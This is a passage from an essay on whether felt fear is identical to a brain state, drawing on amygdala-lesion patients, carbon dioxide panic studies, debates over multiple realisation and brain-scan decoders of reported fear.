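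The researchers also gave her eight questionnaires over three years, and a handheld device that prompted her to rate her emotions at three random moments a day for three months. In 156 entries she consistently gave "afraid", "scared", "nervous" and "fearful" the lowest rating. "Fearless" had the highest average of the fifty emotion words. She reported this lack of fear even though people had held her up at knifepoint and at gunpoint, and she had nearly died in an act of domestic violence. She remembered being upset and angry on these occasions, but not afraid.

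The researchers concluded that S.M.'s deficit is specific to fear. The diary supports this less well than the films do, because she also gave "guilty" and "ashamed" the lowest rating, and the researchers had no diaries from healthy people for comparison. They also took no measurements of her body in the shop or the haunted house. Still, S.M. almost certainly feels little or no fear of threats around her, because so many different tests gave the same result.

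This fits the claim that felt fear = A, but it fits equally well with A being a cause of fear. An injury to both eyes can blind a person, and nobody concludes that seeing takes place in the eyes. Feinstein and colleagues described the amygdala as a trigger. In S.M., the cortical areas that represent the snake are intact, as are the brainstem and hypothalamic circuits that organise the bodily reaction, but in their view the damage disconnects the two.

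S.M. is perhaps the closest real case to James's thought experiment, in which only a cold judgement of danger remains. The match is imperfect because she was highly excited in the haunted house. She also knew what frightens people, but she did not feel fear.

### One breath of carbon dioxide

Feinstein and colleagues suspected that the amygdala matters only for threats outside the body, and predicted that the brainstem would trigger fear of threats inside it. John Wemmie, a psychiatrist at the University of Iowa, expected the opposite. He had found in 2009 that the amygdala in mice detects carbon dioxide directly and produces fear. In people, a breath of air rich in carbon dioxide can cause brief panic.

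Feinstein, Wemmie and others tested S.M. and two other women with the same disease. According to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013), each took one deep breath of a mixture containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide. All three gasped, their heart rates shot up, and they tried to tear off their masks. S.M. cried for help. Afterwards the women called the experience panic and said they had never had such sensations before. The British Psychological Society adds that the other two patients were identical twins and that the panic returned when the researchers repeated the test.

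Before the breath, many of the healthy volunteers sweated and their hearts sped up, while the patients showed no fear. So the patients who panicked during the test had not dreaded it.

Only three of twelve healthy volunteers panicked, which led the researchers to suggest that a working amygdala normally holds panic back. Three patients are weak evidence for this. If the damage made no difference, there would still be about a 4 per cent chance that all three patients were among the six people who panicked, and two of the patients were twins. The case against the identity doesn't depend on this suggestion, because if S.M. felt afraid without a working amygdala, felt fear is not A.

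A defender could deny that the women felt fear. Perhaps they felt a desperate need for air and used the nearest word. BPS asks whether we can be sure that they felt fear as other people do, and answers that S.M. talks about fear appropriately in conversation. Feinstein said that the women "were scared for their lives". Their remark that the sensations were new is awkward for both sides, since it suggests something unlike their ordinary emotions but also means they had little to compare it to. It seems more likely that they were afraid, because someone who gasps, calls for help, pulls off her mask and then says that she panicked gives about as much evidence of terror as anyone can.

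An identity theorist could also split fear into two kinds, as mineralogists split jade, so that fear of outside threats is A and panic is some other brain state. Kim's restricted identities are a precedent, but this division would have to fall within one person. If dread of a bear and dread of suffocation feel alike, the theorist still has to say what brain state they share.

### Two sisters with the same damage

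The twins had already taken part in a study at the University of Bonn, in which Becker, Mihov and colleagues compared them with fifteen healthy women (*Fear Processing and Social Networking in the Absence of a Functional Amygdala*, 2012). The sisters were 36 and had the same mutation. The damaged volume was almost the same in both, at 1.12 and 1.15 cubic centimetres. In both sisters, the disease had destroyed the whole basolateral amygdala, which includes the lateral nucleus, but spared small parts of other regions.

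One sister recognised emotions in photographed faces about as well as the healthy women did. The other misidentified 91.7 per cent of the fearful faces, compared with an average of 16.1 per cent for the healthy women. People normally startle more strongly at a sudden noise while looking at unpleasant pictures, and only the first sister did so. She also had seventeen friends and acquaintances, compared with her sister's nine.

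When the first sister viewed fearful faces in a scanner, part of her left premotor cortex and her inferior parietal lobules were more active than in healthy women. These areas take part in observing and imitating other people's actions, and the researchers proposed that they had taken over some of the amygdala's functions. They could not exclude the possibility that the disease had begun at different ages in the two sisters, or that the remaining amygdala tissue had adapted in only one of them. The first sister might also have learned a strategy for reading faces, such as looking at the eyes, but that would not explain her normal startle.

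None of these tests measured how afraid the sisters felt, and a person can recognise terror in a photograph without being terrified. The study therefore shows that a brain can respond normally to signals of fear after losing most of the amygdala, which matters for claims about defensive responses. Philosophers later disputed whether the twins are also a case of multiple realisation. The carbon dioxide test is better evidence about felt fear, because both sisters panicked.

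### Threats that nobody sees

Most evidence for the opposite case, amygdala activity without felt fear, comes from people with healthy brains. In a masking experiment, researchers flash a threatening picture and follow it so quickly with another image that the viewer denies having seen it. The hidden picture still activates the amygdala and produces bodily responses, but viewers report no fear, even when told to attend closely to their feelings.

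People with blindsight show a similar pattern. Damage to the visual cortex has left them unable to see anything in part of their visual field, though they can respond to some things there. Threats in the blind area activate the amygdala and produce bodily responses, but the patients say they see nothing and report no fear.

Conditioning and conscious memory of the training can also occur separately. LeDoux describes patients with damage to the hippocampus, a structure needed for conscious memory, who acquire the conditioned response but cannot remember the training. Patients with amygdala damage remember the training but do not acquire the response.

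In the Bonn study, the healthy women's amygdalas responded more to happy faces than to neutral ones, although the happy faces presumably did not frighten them. This is a problem for the claim that fear is amygdala activity.

A defender could reply that fear is only a strong or special kind of amygdala activity, which hidden pictures and happy faces do not produce. This is reasonable, and LeDoux grants that people sometimes learn more weakly from masked threats. But it does not address the carbon dioxide cases. The viewers may also have felt a faint fear that they could not report. Block has argued that people can have experiences that their thinking cannot access, and Perry had raised a similar doubt about the animals in Cannon's argument. Unlike those animals, the subjects in the masking experiments can talk, but we must still assume that people who report no fear feel none, which seems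 right for fear strong enough to matter to anyone.

Felt fear is therefore not identical to amygdala activity, and each can probably occur without the other. This does not refute the identity theory itself, because felt fear may be some other physical state that often involves the amygdala.

### LeDoux changes his terms

LeDoux thought the carbon dioxide result could surprise only people who believed the amygdala produces feelings of fear. He blamed that belief on vocabulary he had helped to spread, and wrote in 2014 that calling the circuit a fear system "was a mistake that has led to much confusion."

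LeDoux proposed using "fear" only for the feeling, renaming fear conditioning "threat conditioning" and the fear system a "defensive survival circuit." Such circuits are common. Flies have circuits that control freezing, and even single-celled organisms, which have no nerves, move away from harmful chemicals. He concludes that although all organisms face danger, not all of them feel fear.

On LeDoux's account, when the walker sees the bear, her sensory system sends the information along separate routes. One goes to the amygdala, which triggers the freezing and the racing heart, and another goes to the cortex, which assembles the feeling. The feeling therefore doesn't cause the first reaction. Cannon's thalamic theory had much the same arrangement. LeDoux adds that the body's reaction feeds back to the cortex and can intensify the fear, so he also keeps part of James's theory.

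LeDoux compares fear to soup. Salt, garlic, onions, carrots and chicken can be made into soup, but they exist for other reasons and can go into other dishes. In the same way, the brain can make fear out of survival circuit activity, arousal, bodily feedback, memories and thoughts, none of which is itself emotional. He holds that no single ingredient is essential. A person can fear an examination, or her eventual death, with little contribution from the circuit that responds to threats such as bears.

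If that is right, terror of a bear and dread of an exam may have few ingredients in common. An identity theorist would then have to look for the physical kind that the two fears share in the process that combines the ingredients.

### A higher-order theory of felt fear

In *A higher-order theory of emotional consciousness* (2017), LeDoux and the philosopher Richard Brown argue that emotions become conscious in the same way as perceptions do, through networks in the prefrontal, parietal and insular cortex. Higher-order theories hold that a state is conscious only if the brain represents it in a further state. Armstrong's account of introspection was an early, related view.

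Their example is a snake at your feet:

1. The visual cortex represents the snake.
2. Networks in the cortex combine this with memories, including the fact that snakes can harm people. The result is a representation of a representation, and it is not yet conscious.
3. The brain represents that state in turn, which makes you aware of a dangerous situation.
4. If the unconscious state in step 2 also includes information about you, you are aware that *you* are in danger.
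5. The amygdala's effects on the brain and body, together with what you have learned about fear since childhood, make this an experience of fear.

LeDoux and Brown offer four kinds of evidence that the amygdala circuit is not itself the source of the feeling of fear. The first is that people's reported fear matches their behaviour and bodily reactions poorly, which would be odd if one circuit produced all three. The others are the masking experiments, blindsight, and the patients with amygdala damage. This evidence counts against the amygdala as the source much more than it supports the five steps, and someone who placed felt fear in another subcortical area could accept most of it.

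S.M. is also a harder case than LeDoux and Brown allow. They predict that damage to a defensive circuit will mute fear without eliminating it, and they cite the carbon dioxide study in support. But S.M.'s cortex can represent a snake, she knew that the large ones might bite, and at knifepoint she had every reason to believe that she herself was in danger. She seems to have been capable of the first four steps, yet she recalls no fear. LeDoux and Brown can reply that she lacked what the amygdala adds at step 5, but that makes the amygdala look nearly essential to fear of threats of this kind.

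LeDoux and Brown hold that a person can never be mistaken about which emotion she is feeling, because the emotion is the experience, though Armstrong allowed for such mistakes. LeDoux and Brown also suspect that only humans are self-aware in the way step 4 requires. Other animals might know that danger is near, but on this theory they would not feel fear. Putnam's octopus would then be no counterexample to an identity theory of felt fear, but LeDoux himself doubts that science can determine what animals feel.

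The theory is not quite an identity theory. According to LeDoux and Brown, a state is fear because of what it represents, and a functionalist could add that something other than a human cortex might represent the same things. Levine's question also remains, because the five steps don't explain why a brain that represents its own states in this way should feel terror.

### What the word "fear" names

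Jaak Panksepp, a neuroscientist who studied emotion in animals, located the feeling of fear below the cortex. As LeDoux and Brown describe his view, mammals inherit a subcortical system he called FEAR, and its activity gives them a feeling even if they cannot reflect on it. On this view, the human cortex adds the ability to notice the feeling and talk about it. Antonio Damasio, one of the researchers who tested S.M., is closer to James because he holds that basic feelings arise when the brain registers changes in the body. He first emphasized the cortex's role in feeling but later placed its core in subcortical areas.

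The carbon dioxide study does not show which of these views is right. The researchers suggested that the panic might come from the brainstem, the diencephalon (which includes the thalamus and hypothalamus) or the insular cortex. The first two would fit Panksepp's view, but the insula is part of LeDoux and Brown's network. The effects of electrically stimulating the amygdala are just as hard to interpret. Some researchers argue that fear must be present there because stimulation leads people to report it. LeDoux and Brown answer that the reports are vague, and that stimulation may simply arouse people, who then interpret the arousal as fear. They take this explanation from Schachter, whose experiment with Singer others have failed to replicate.

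Part of the disagreement is about what the word "fear" means. Adolphs (2013), in *The Biology of Fear*, wrote that the scientific study of fear had reached no consensus, and that rodent studies show highly specific fear circuits while human brain imaging seems to show the opposite. Mobbs (2019), in *Viewpoints*, asked six researchers, including Adolphs and LeDoux, to define fear and got six different answers.

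Michael Fanselow, one of the four veterans who had answered LeDoux, uses "fear" for the whole system of behaviour, physiology and experience that evolved for defence against predators (Fanselow 2018, *Emotion, motivation and function*). He told Mobbs that the system deals with threats from outside the body, which excludes toxins, for example. On that definition, panic from carbon dioxide may not be fear, and S.M. is a woman without fear. This would remove a counterexample by definition, but it would not change what she felt. Fanselow also refuses to separate the circuits for feeling and action. He argues that feelings which never changed what an animal did would have no biological meaning, and that evolution would have eliminated them if they cost energy. Epiphenomenalists would have to answer this argument too.

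Ralph Adolphs, who worked on the S.M. study, defines fear as a state that explains an animal's behaviour towards threats, whether or not the animal is conscious of it. He is agnostic about how this state relates to the feeling of fear. He expects the neural details of fear in an octopus to be very different from those in a rat or a human. His view is similar to Putnam's but draws on better biology. Both are stronger objections to identifying the functional state with a brain state than to identifying felt fear with one.

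Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory is the most damaging to type identity. She holds that the brain constantly predicts what will happen in the body and the world, and builds each instance of fear from past experiences that resemble the present situation. On her view, fear has no fixed pattern in the brain or in behaviour, and she points out that people sometimes laugh or fall asleep when threatened. If she is right, even one person's fears may share no physical kind, and Lewis's and Kim's restricted identities fail along with the general one. Token identity would be unaffected.

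Researchers could settle some of these disagreements by agreeing on terms. Adolphs and LeDoux can accept all the same facts about a freezing rat, yet Adolphs says that it is afraid and LeDoux says only that it is defending itself. Barrett and Panksepp disagree on the factual question of whether a recurring brain pattern underlies fear. From 2019, researchers looked for such a pattern by trying to predict reported fear from whole-brain scans.

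The Transmitter's *Why emotion research is stuck* proposes a middle way, which is to study how animals infer danger, whether or not they are conscious of it. In one experiment, rodents learn that two neutral stimuli go together. The researchers then pair one of them with something unpleasant, and the animals come to treat the other as a threat too, though nothing bad has ever followed it. A representation in the medial prefrontal cortex links both stimuli to the unpleasant event and coordinates the simpler learning in the amygdala. This kind of inference resembles human anxiety more closely than freezing at a tone does, which makes it promising for comparing rodents and humans. But it leaves open whether rodents feel fear, because the experiments would give the same results whether or not the animals felt anything.

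## The identity theory defended again, from 1999

Neuroscientists who study fear in rats hope to learn about fear in people, which makes sense only if rat and human brains are alike in the relevant ways. In 1999 the philosophers William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued that much of neuroscience depends on this assumption. They thought that if mental states had as many different physical bases as Putnam supposed, comparing species should have taught neuroscientists very little, but it has taught them a great deal.

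### Coarse minds and fine brains

Bechtel and Mundale's best-known point is about grain, or how finely we divide things into kinds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they noticed that philosophers divide mental states coarsely and brain states finely. Philosophers count a person and an octopus as sharing a mental state if their behaviour is loosely similar, but as having different brain states if their anatomy differs slightly. Classifying this way makes multiple realisation appear everywhere. We could get the opposite result just as easily by dividing minds finely and brains coarsely. Bechtel and Mundale held that identities across species appear when we use the same grain for both.

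This works for fear up to a point. If we call a state "fear" whenever danger causes it and it makes the animal protect itself, our description of the brain should be equally rough, perhaps "strong activity in the amygdala and the circuits it drives". The rat and the walker then share both the mental state and the brain state. If we describe the states in more detail, they share neither, because the walker knows that bears can kill people and has the cortex to dwell on it. But the octopus has no amygdala, so a description that also covered it would have to be something like "activity in whatever cells detect threats and organise defence". A functionalist would accept that description, because it identifies the cells only by what they do.

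Korbinian Brodmann's maps of the cortex and David Ferrier's electrical stimulation experiments both drew on several species, and most studies of the brain since have used animals. Bechtel also argued, with Robert McCauley, that scientists adopt identities early, as working hypotheses that guide research. On this view, "fear is amygdala activity" was a useful claim even though it turned out to be false, because it gave researchers something to test.

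Putnam's defenders were not persuaded. Ken Aizawa replied in 2009 that scientists can compare brains across species whether or not the brains produce mental states in the same way. This seems right, since a comparison can reveal differences as well as likenesses. In 2010 Carrie Figdor observed that people still argued for multiple realisation in living creatures mainly from intuition and analogy, and she tried to supply better evidence. She drew on what neuroscientists call "degeneracy", in which structurally different parts can perform the same function. Brain scans often show different areas active in different people doing the same task, or in one person on different occasions. Figdor concluded that some cases of degeneracy are probably multiple realisation and some are not, since a person's two kidneys, for example, merely do the same job twice.

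### Corkscrews

To sort such cases we need a standard for when a physical difference matters. Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book*, proposed one in 2016. They began from the use that philosophers make of multiple realisation, which is to refute the identity theory, and asked what sort of variation could do that. Their answer is that things of types A and B are multiple realisers of one kind when:

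1. One way of classifying them puts As and Bs in the same kind.
2. Another way of classifying them, usually by a more basic science, puts them in different kinds.
3. The features that separate them in the second classification are among those that unite them in the first.
4. The difference between them is distinct from the individual differences that already exist within the shared kind.

The third and fourth conditions do most of the work. Corkscrews all pull corks, so they are one kind by function, but we can also classify them by how they are built:

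| Two corkscrews that differ in | Multiple realisation? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the handle | No | Colour does nothing to remove a cork, so condition 3 fails |
| Slight difference in handle length | No | Length matters, but this is ordinary variation, so condition 4 fails |
| One hinged lever or two levers | Yes | Each removes the cork by a different mechanism |

Two corkscrews, one steel and one aluminium, don't count as multiple realisation either, provided both metals are rigid enough. This rules out many examples philosophers had taken for granted, because two brains can differ in size, shape and chemistry and still work the same way. Putnam himself had noted how similar octopus and mammal eyes are. Both work like a camera, so Polger and Shapiro count them as one mechanism, but they do count a camera eye and a fly's compound eye as multiple realisation.

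### The rewired ferrets

Brain plasticity seems to offer better examples. In one experiment, researchers surgically rerouted signals from the eyes of developing ferrets to the part of the thalamus that normally handles hearing, and from there to the auditory cortex. The animals could see. If sight can occur in the auditory cortex, one mental capacity seems to have two physical bases.

Polger and Shapiro deny this. On the first condition, they point out that the rewired ferrets were worse than normal ferrets at telling visual patterns apart, so the two groups do not have quite the same capacity. On the second, the rewired auditory cortex had developed columns of cells that respond to lines at particular angles, as a normal visual cortex does. On the fourth, Levin (2016) adds in a review of *The Multiple Realization Book* that the ferrets' sight resembled normal sight to the extent that their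 auditory cortex had come to resemble a visual cortex. Where the brains differed, sight differed too, so the difference between the brains does not count as another way of producing the same sight.

The evidence about the cells is convincing, but the evidence about performance is weaker. A short-sighted man sees less well than his neighbour, and nobody concludes that he is in a different kind of mental state. Mazviita Chirimuuta also objects that living systems often keep a function going while the parts beneath it change, which biologists call robustness. The fourth condition would probably exclude many such cases, so she suspects it misses something important about how organisms work.

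### The twins

The twins who lost most of the amygdala are a harder case for the identity theorist. One of them still recognizes fear in faces normally, and we can test that ability against the four conditions by comparing her with healthy women.

1. *Do they have the same ability?* On the tests she took, they do. Unlike the ferrets, she did not perform noticeably worse.
2. *Do their brains differ in kind?* Probably. Parts of her premotor and parietal cortex may have taken over work from the amygdala. If the surviving scraps of her amygdala do the work, the answer is less clear.
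3. *Does the difference affect how they do it?* Nobody knows. Her cortex might recognise terror by rehearsing the expression it sees, while a healthy amygdala does so by directing attention to the eyes. That would be like one lever and two. But both brains might use the same method in different places.
4. *Is it more than individual variation?* It seems so. Healthy women differ from one another in how well they read faces, but her brain differs greatly from theirs while her score does not.

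She is therefore a better candidate than the ferrets, and whether she qualifies depends on the third condition. An identity theorist could argue that healthy women also use these areas of cortex when they look at faces, and that she just uses them more.

Recognising fear is different from feeling it, however. The evidence on felt fear comes from the carbon dioxide test, in which both twins panicked, as did some of the healthy volunteers. If we accept their reports, the first condition is met. We cannot tell whether the second is met, because nobody has identified the brain state that their panic consists in. It may arise in the brainstem in both the twins and the volunteers, in which case the damage to the twins' brains would be irrelevant, like a difference in colour between two corkscrews. So the test does not show that felt fear has two physical bases.

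### Splitting kinds

When two creatures differ physically in a way that matters, an identity theorist can still say they are in different mental states. Philosophers call this kind-splitting. For example, sea slugs, mice and people all have memory, but their nervous systems are very different. Polger and Shapiro treat "memory" as a broad heading that covers several related states, each with its own physical basis.

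Critics can object that this saves the theory by redefinition. If the defender responds to every example of one mental state with two physical bases by saying that there were two mental states all along, no evidence could count against the theory. Kim's local reductions faced a similar charge. Polger and Shapiro answer that scientists have found real psychological differences between the states they separate, and Levin thinks this is a good defence in principle. But the defence works only where someone could detect the psychological difference without first looking at the brain.

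A theorist who separates dread of a bear from the panic that carbon dioxide causes would have to meet this standard. The patients have little dread to compare with their panic, so they cannot tell us whether the two feel alike, but healthy people who have experienced both could. If they reported two quite different feelings, the distinction would have independent support. If they could not tell the feelings apart, the theorist would be redefining fear to suit the theory.

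Aizawa and Carl Gillett argued in 2011 that scientists do not always split a kind that has several physical bases. They can also keep it and accept the variety, depending on what psychologists need the kind for. In *Cognitive ontology in terms of cognitive homology*, Krickel and Goddu propose a rule based on evolution. A bat's wing and a human arm are homologous because both are versions of one inherited forearm. Similarly, they propose that two species share a mental capacity only if the same developmental mechanism, including learning, produces it in both. To find out whether birdsong and human syntax are one capacity, we would have to compare how young birds and infants acquire them. Balari and Lorenzo also use homology to reopen the case for the identity theory.

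This rule is less arbitrary than splitting case by case, and it probably groups the conditioned fear of rats and people together. It would probably separate human fear from octopus fear, since the octopus's brain evolved independently. But it would separate them even if they felt exactly the same, so it is a poor rule for anyone studying felt fear.

### Has identity become too easy?

Aizawa and Gillett use a looser standard for multiple realisation, on which it occurs whenever different properties of a thing's parts give the whole the same property. They find it at every level, from the proteins in nerve cells to social behaviour. Aizawa's clearest cases are those in which one difference makes up for another. Electrical resistance gives a simple illustration, because the resistance of a wire is

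*R* = *ρL*/*A*

where *ρ* depends on the material, *L* is the length and *A* the area of the cross-section. If we double both the length and the area, the resistance is exactly the same. Cases like this answer the suspicion, which Shapiro had raised in 2000, that things which work differently never do exactly the same job.

But they do not threaten the identity theory, since nobody concludes from them that resistance is not a physical property. Polger and Shapiro therefore demand more. The two sides disagree in the same way about the light-sensitive proteins in the eye, which vary slightly among people with normal colour vision. Aizawa and Gillett call this variation multiple realisation, while Polger and Shapiro compare it to handles of different lengths.

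Levin agrees that Aizawa and Gillett make multiple realisation too easy to find, but she worries that Polger and Shapiro make identity too easy to find. They put the ferrets' two kinds of cortex in one physical kind because the cells have a similar arrangement. She asks whether that likeness is physical or a likeness in what the cells do. Her stronger example is their reply to critics who say that a machine could have a mind like ours without having a brain like ours. Polger and Shapiro say this begs the question, because a machine that really resembled us psychologically might have processing units relevantly like ours. Levin answers that if silicon circuits can be relevantly like neurons, the standard for likeness is so generous that the case looks more like multiple realisation than identity.

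Endicott, in *The Counter-Revolution over Multiple Realization*, draws the same consequence. On their reading of the test, he says, a brain of neurons and a brain of computer chips that worked by the same principles would be no more different than a steel watch and a titanium one. In the case of fear, N would then be a kind of organisation that many materials could have. This theory is defensible, but Putnam could have accepted most of it, and it is very different from Place's claim that an experience is a brain process. Danny Booth has likewise complained that little separates their view from traditional functionalism.

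Endicott was also puzzled that a book in defence of mind-brain identities proposes hardly any. He expected claims such as that sharp pain is activity in a certain type of nerve fibre. Polger and Shapiro defend only the modest view that identities play a substantial part in the best overall account of mind and brain. Baysan, in *Review of Polger & Shapiro's The Multiple Realization Book*, accuses them of changing the rules by asking functionalists to show that *all* mental kinds have several physical bases, while asking identity theorists to show only that *some* do not. The complaint is fair, although Putnam had set rules that favoured functionalists when he required his opponents to claim that every mental state is a brain state. The modest view may well be true, but it leaves open whether felt fear is identical to a brain state.

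### Stroke, Braille and echoes

Maimon and Hemmo (2022), in *Does Neuroplasticity Support the Hypothesis of Multiple Realizability?*, go further and argue that plasticity is evidence *for* type identity. One of their cases is recovery from a stroke that damages the language areas of the left hemisphere. In the following months, the matching areas on the right become active during language tasks, as if a second physical basis had taken over. But the connections on the right existed before the stroke, and the left hemisphere had been suppressing them. The right hemisphere also supports only limited speech, and people recover best when part of the left temporal lobe survives and starts working again.

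When blind people read Braille, their primary visual cortex is active. Sighted volunteers who wore blindfolds showed the same activity after several days, and lost it almost as soon as they took the blindfolds off. New connections could not have grown and vanished so quickly, so the visual cortex must already have had links to touch. The visual cortex also responds in blind people who find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes.

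Maimon and Hemmo argue that these cases are not multiple realisation, whether or not the blind reader's experience is a kind of seeing. If it is, the same mental state goes with the same brain activity, as the identity theory predicts. If it is not, two different experiences go with the same brain activity, which is the reverse of multiple realisation.

The first half of this argument, about existing connections, is a useful correction. The dilemma is weaker, because activity in the visual cortex is only part of brain activity. The signals reaching the visual cortex began at the fingertips in a blind reader and at the eyes in a sighted one, and their experiences can differ because their brain states differ elsewhere. That would be consistent with physicalism but not support the claim that vision is activity in the visual cortex.

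Maimon and Hemmo also set a strict standard for multiple realisation, which in their view occurs only if the physical bases share no relevant physical property. They use Flat Physicalism, which Hemmo developed with Orly Shenker, to explain how very different brains could share such a property. Countless arrangements of molecules give a gas the same temperature, and two frightened brains might similarly differ in almost every detail but share one large-scale property that *is* fear. Nobody has identified that property, so the proposal gives only the form an answer would take.

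### What a perfect match leaves open

Suppose all of this succeeds and every creature that feels fear, including octopuses, turns out to be in brain state N when it is afraid. Putnam's argument against identifying fear with N would fail, but the objection that the theory omits experience would remain. A dualist could accept the match, and it would not explain why N feels like fear.

Maimon and Hemmo say that they set metaphysical arguments aside, and that establishing identity would take a further one. Polger and Shapiro are more dismissive, joking that "stories about Commander Data are not data" (Data is the android in *Star Trek*). In *Evidence and Modality*, they explain that they are not merely postponing such arguments. They think claims about what is possible need evidence just as claims about what is actual do, and that nobody has special knowledge of possibilities that evidence could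 not overturn.

This is a reasonable demand of someone who cites green Martians against the identity theory. It is less effective against Levine, whose argument doesn't depend on imaginary creatures, and Chalmers would say that no amount of evidence about the brain could settle the matter.

### Fear as something the whole animal does

Myin and Zahnoun (2018), in *Reincarnating the Identity Theory*, do try to answer the complaint about experience. They point out that the idea of identity does not require the mind to be identical with the brain. On their embodied identity theory, an experience is identical with an interaction between a whole organism and its surroundings. For example, we feel the softness of a sponge by squeezing it, and the feeling changes if we stop or squeeze too hard. They argue that such matches between the interaction and the experience are a reason to identify the two.

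Fear suits this proposal better than an after-image does. The walker's terror involves a pounding heart, stiff legs and eyes fixed on the bear. It rises when the bear stands up and fades when the bear turns away. The theory can include everything James listed, and it can treat the trembling itself as part of the fear, whereas James thought the fear was only the feeling of trembling. Myin and Zahnoun mention fear among the phenomena that start to make sense once we think of an organism as having needs and a point of view.

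Nightmares are a difficulty for Myin and Zahnoun. A woman who dreams of a bear lies still in a safe bed, and her terror may feel just as it would on the path. They allow past interactions to count, and she has presumably learned to fear bears from somewhere. But if the two terrors feel the same, it is hard to see how a bear's presence can be part of what both terrors are. The state of her brain and body is a better candidate.

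Myin and Zahnoun reply that Putnam's argument does not address what the identity theory claims. To say that a person and an octopus are both in pain, though their physical states differ, is to compare two descriptions, one mental and one physical. The identity theory, as they understand it, says that what a subject lives through is the same event that an observer can describe. They regard types as categories that people adopt for their purposes, and deny that two animals literally share one. This avoids Putnam's argument, but it also gives up the claim he was attacking and leaves something close to token identity.

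They explain the sense that science leaves something out by saying that nobody can live through an experience and observe it from outside at the same time. They compare this to the Necker cube, a line drawing that we can see as facing either way but never both at once. On their view, there is no missing fact for future science to supply. They accept that someone may still wonder why the world contains interactions that are experiences, but they treat this as a question about existence that science cannot answer. The comparison explains well why reading about fear is unlike being afraid. It does less to explain why this particular interaction should feel like terror, since the rise and fall of the fear with the bear would match N's activity just as well.

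### Where philosophers stand

Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, questioned 1,785 English-speaking philosophers from around the world. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 52 per cent accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind and 32 per cent towards non-physicalism. A smaller group of 1,020 answered a question about consciousness in particular, and could choose more than one view:

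| View of consciousness | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|
| Functionalism | 33% |
| Dualism | 22% |
| Identity theory | 13% |
| Panpsychism | 8% |
| Eliminativism | 5% |
| Other | 29% |

The identity theory is therefore a minority view, but it has far more support than the usual story of its refutation in 1967 suggests. The objection that it omits experience has wider appeal. Sixty-two per cent said that there is a hard problem of consciousness, and 30 per cent said that there is not. Thirty-seven per cent thought zombies conceivable but impossible, which is the type-B materialist's position, while 24 per cent thought them possible and 16 per cent thought them inconceivable. These answers are six years old and predate some of the recent work on plasticity.

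In the same survey, 89 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that cats are conscious, with 65 per cent saying the same of fish and 35 per cent of flies. This suggests that most philosophers would grant Putnam the kind of premise he needs, that animals with brains quite unlike ours have experiences.

Figdor's recent work starts from that variety. Figdor (2024), in *Individuating Cognitive Characters*, argues that we should classify mental abilities as biologists classify other evolved traits, and one of her examples is the praying mantis's depth vision. Figdor (2025), in *The 21st Century Mind/Body Problem*, says that researchers must map types of mind on to the evolutionary tree before relating them to types of brain. In a paper of the same name from August 2026, Figdor argues that the old question about a human mind and a human body is giving way to one about how diverse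 minds are related, and considers what this implies for claims about artificial consciousness. In early 2026 she also worked on a project, *Biological Modality and the Mind/Body Problem*, about whether a mind requires a brain, or at least neurons. The claim that it does is hard to defend in biology, where most rules have exceptions.

Place and Putnam both began with a human state and asked which physical states could be identical to it. On Figdor's approach, biologists would first have to work out which animals have which kinds of fear. The walker's terror might then turn out to be one kind in a family of related states, and the identity theorist would have to say whether fear is that kind alone or the whole family.

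## Predicting felt fear from brain scans, from 2019

Panksepp thought that one inherited brain system underlies felt fear, whereas Barrett thinks that fear has no fixed pattern in the brain. Starting in 2019, researchers tested these views by training computer programs, called decoders, to predict from a brain scan how afraid a person says she is. If a decoder trained on some people's fears also worked on other people and other fears, that would be evidence that those fears share something physical.

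### How a decoder works

A functional MRI scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, which accompany changes in the activity of nearby nerve cells. The scan divides the brain into tens of thousands of small blocks called voxels, each about three millimetres across. When a volunteer looks at a picture of a spider, the scan produces one number for each voxel, and she rates her fear with another number.

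A simple decoder multiplies each voxel's activity by a weight and adds up the results:

predicted rating = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Each *x* is the activity of one voxel, each *w* is that voxel's weight, and *b* is a constant. Suppose a brain had only two voxels, with weights of 2 and −1, and *b* were 1. If their activity were 1.5 and 0.5, the predicted rating would be 1 + (2 × 1.5) + (−1 × 0.5) = 3.5. In training, the program adjusts the weights until its predictions come close to the ratings people gave.

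Because there are far more voxels than ratings, some set of weights will fit almost any ratings, even random ones. Researchers therefore test a decoder on people whose scans were not used to train it. A voxel can have a large weight even though it has nothing to do with fear. If one voxel responds to both fear and breathing, and its neighbour responds only to breathing, a good decoder will subtract the neighbour's activity, which gives the neighbour a large weight.

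Researchers usually report accuracy as a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when the predictions have no relation to the ratings and 1 when they rise and fall in exact proportion to them. The square of *r* is the share of the variation in the ratings that the predictions account for. Some researchers instead report the "area under the curve", which is roughly the chance that the decoder will score a more fearful scan above a less fearful one. Guessing gives 0.5.

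### Fear ratings and sweating fingers

In *Multivoxel pattern analysis reveals dissociations between subjective fear and its physiological correlates*, Taschereau-Dumouchel, Kawato and Lau (2019) trained one decoder to predict people's fear ratings from brain scans and another to predict their sweating. The 31 volunteers, each very afraid of at least one common animal, rated their fear of thirty kinds of animal from 0 to 5 without seeing any pictures. They then spent an hour in the scanner looking at 3,600 pictures of those animals and of objects such as hammers and chairs, while electrodes on two fingers measured skin conductance, which rises with sweat.

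Both decoders had an area under the curve of about 0.85 when the researchers averaged each person's scans by level of fear. This figure was about 0.70 for twelve new people who did the same task, and 0.62 for single pictures from the original volunteers. Both decoders did about as well on three patients with diagnosed phobias, but only weakly predicted responses in a different task.

Across the thirty kinds of animal, fear ratings and sweating correlated at 0.43, so either measure accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. Parts of the prefrontal cortex, particularly the middle frontal gyrus, predicted the ratings better than the sweating, while the amygdala, the insula and the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex predicted the sweating better. Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues thought this favoured theories like LeDoux's, which place the feeling in the cortex.

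The way the researchers measured fear may explain part of this contrast. The volunteers had rated each kind of animal in advance, so every picture of a snake had the same rating, and a decoder could do fairly well by distinguishing snakes from robins. Visual areas at the back of the brain were among the better predictors of the ratings, as we would expect if the decoder did this. Recognising animals would have helped the sweating decoder less, because the researchers measured sweat for each picture. Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues also acknowledged that some of the prefrontal activity might reflect attention or working memory.

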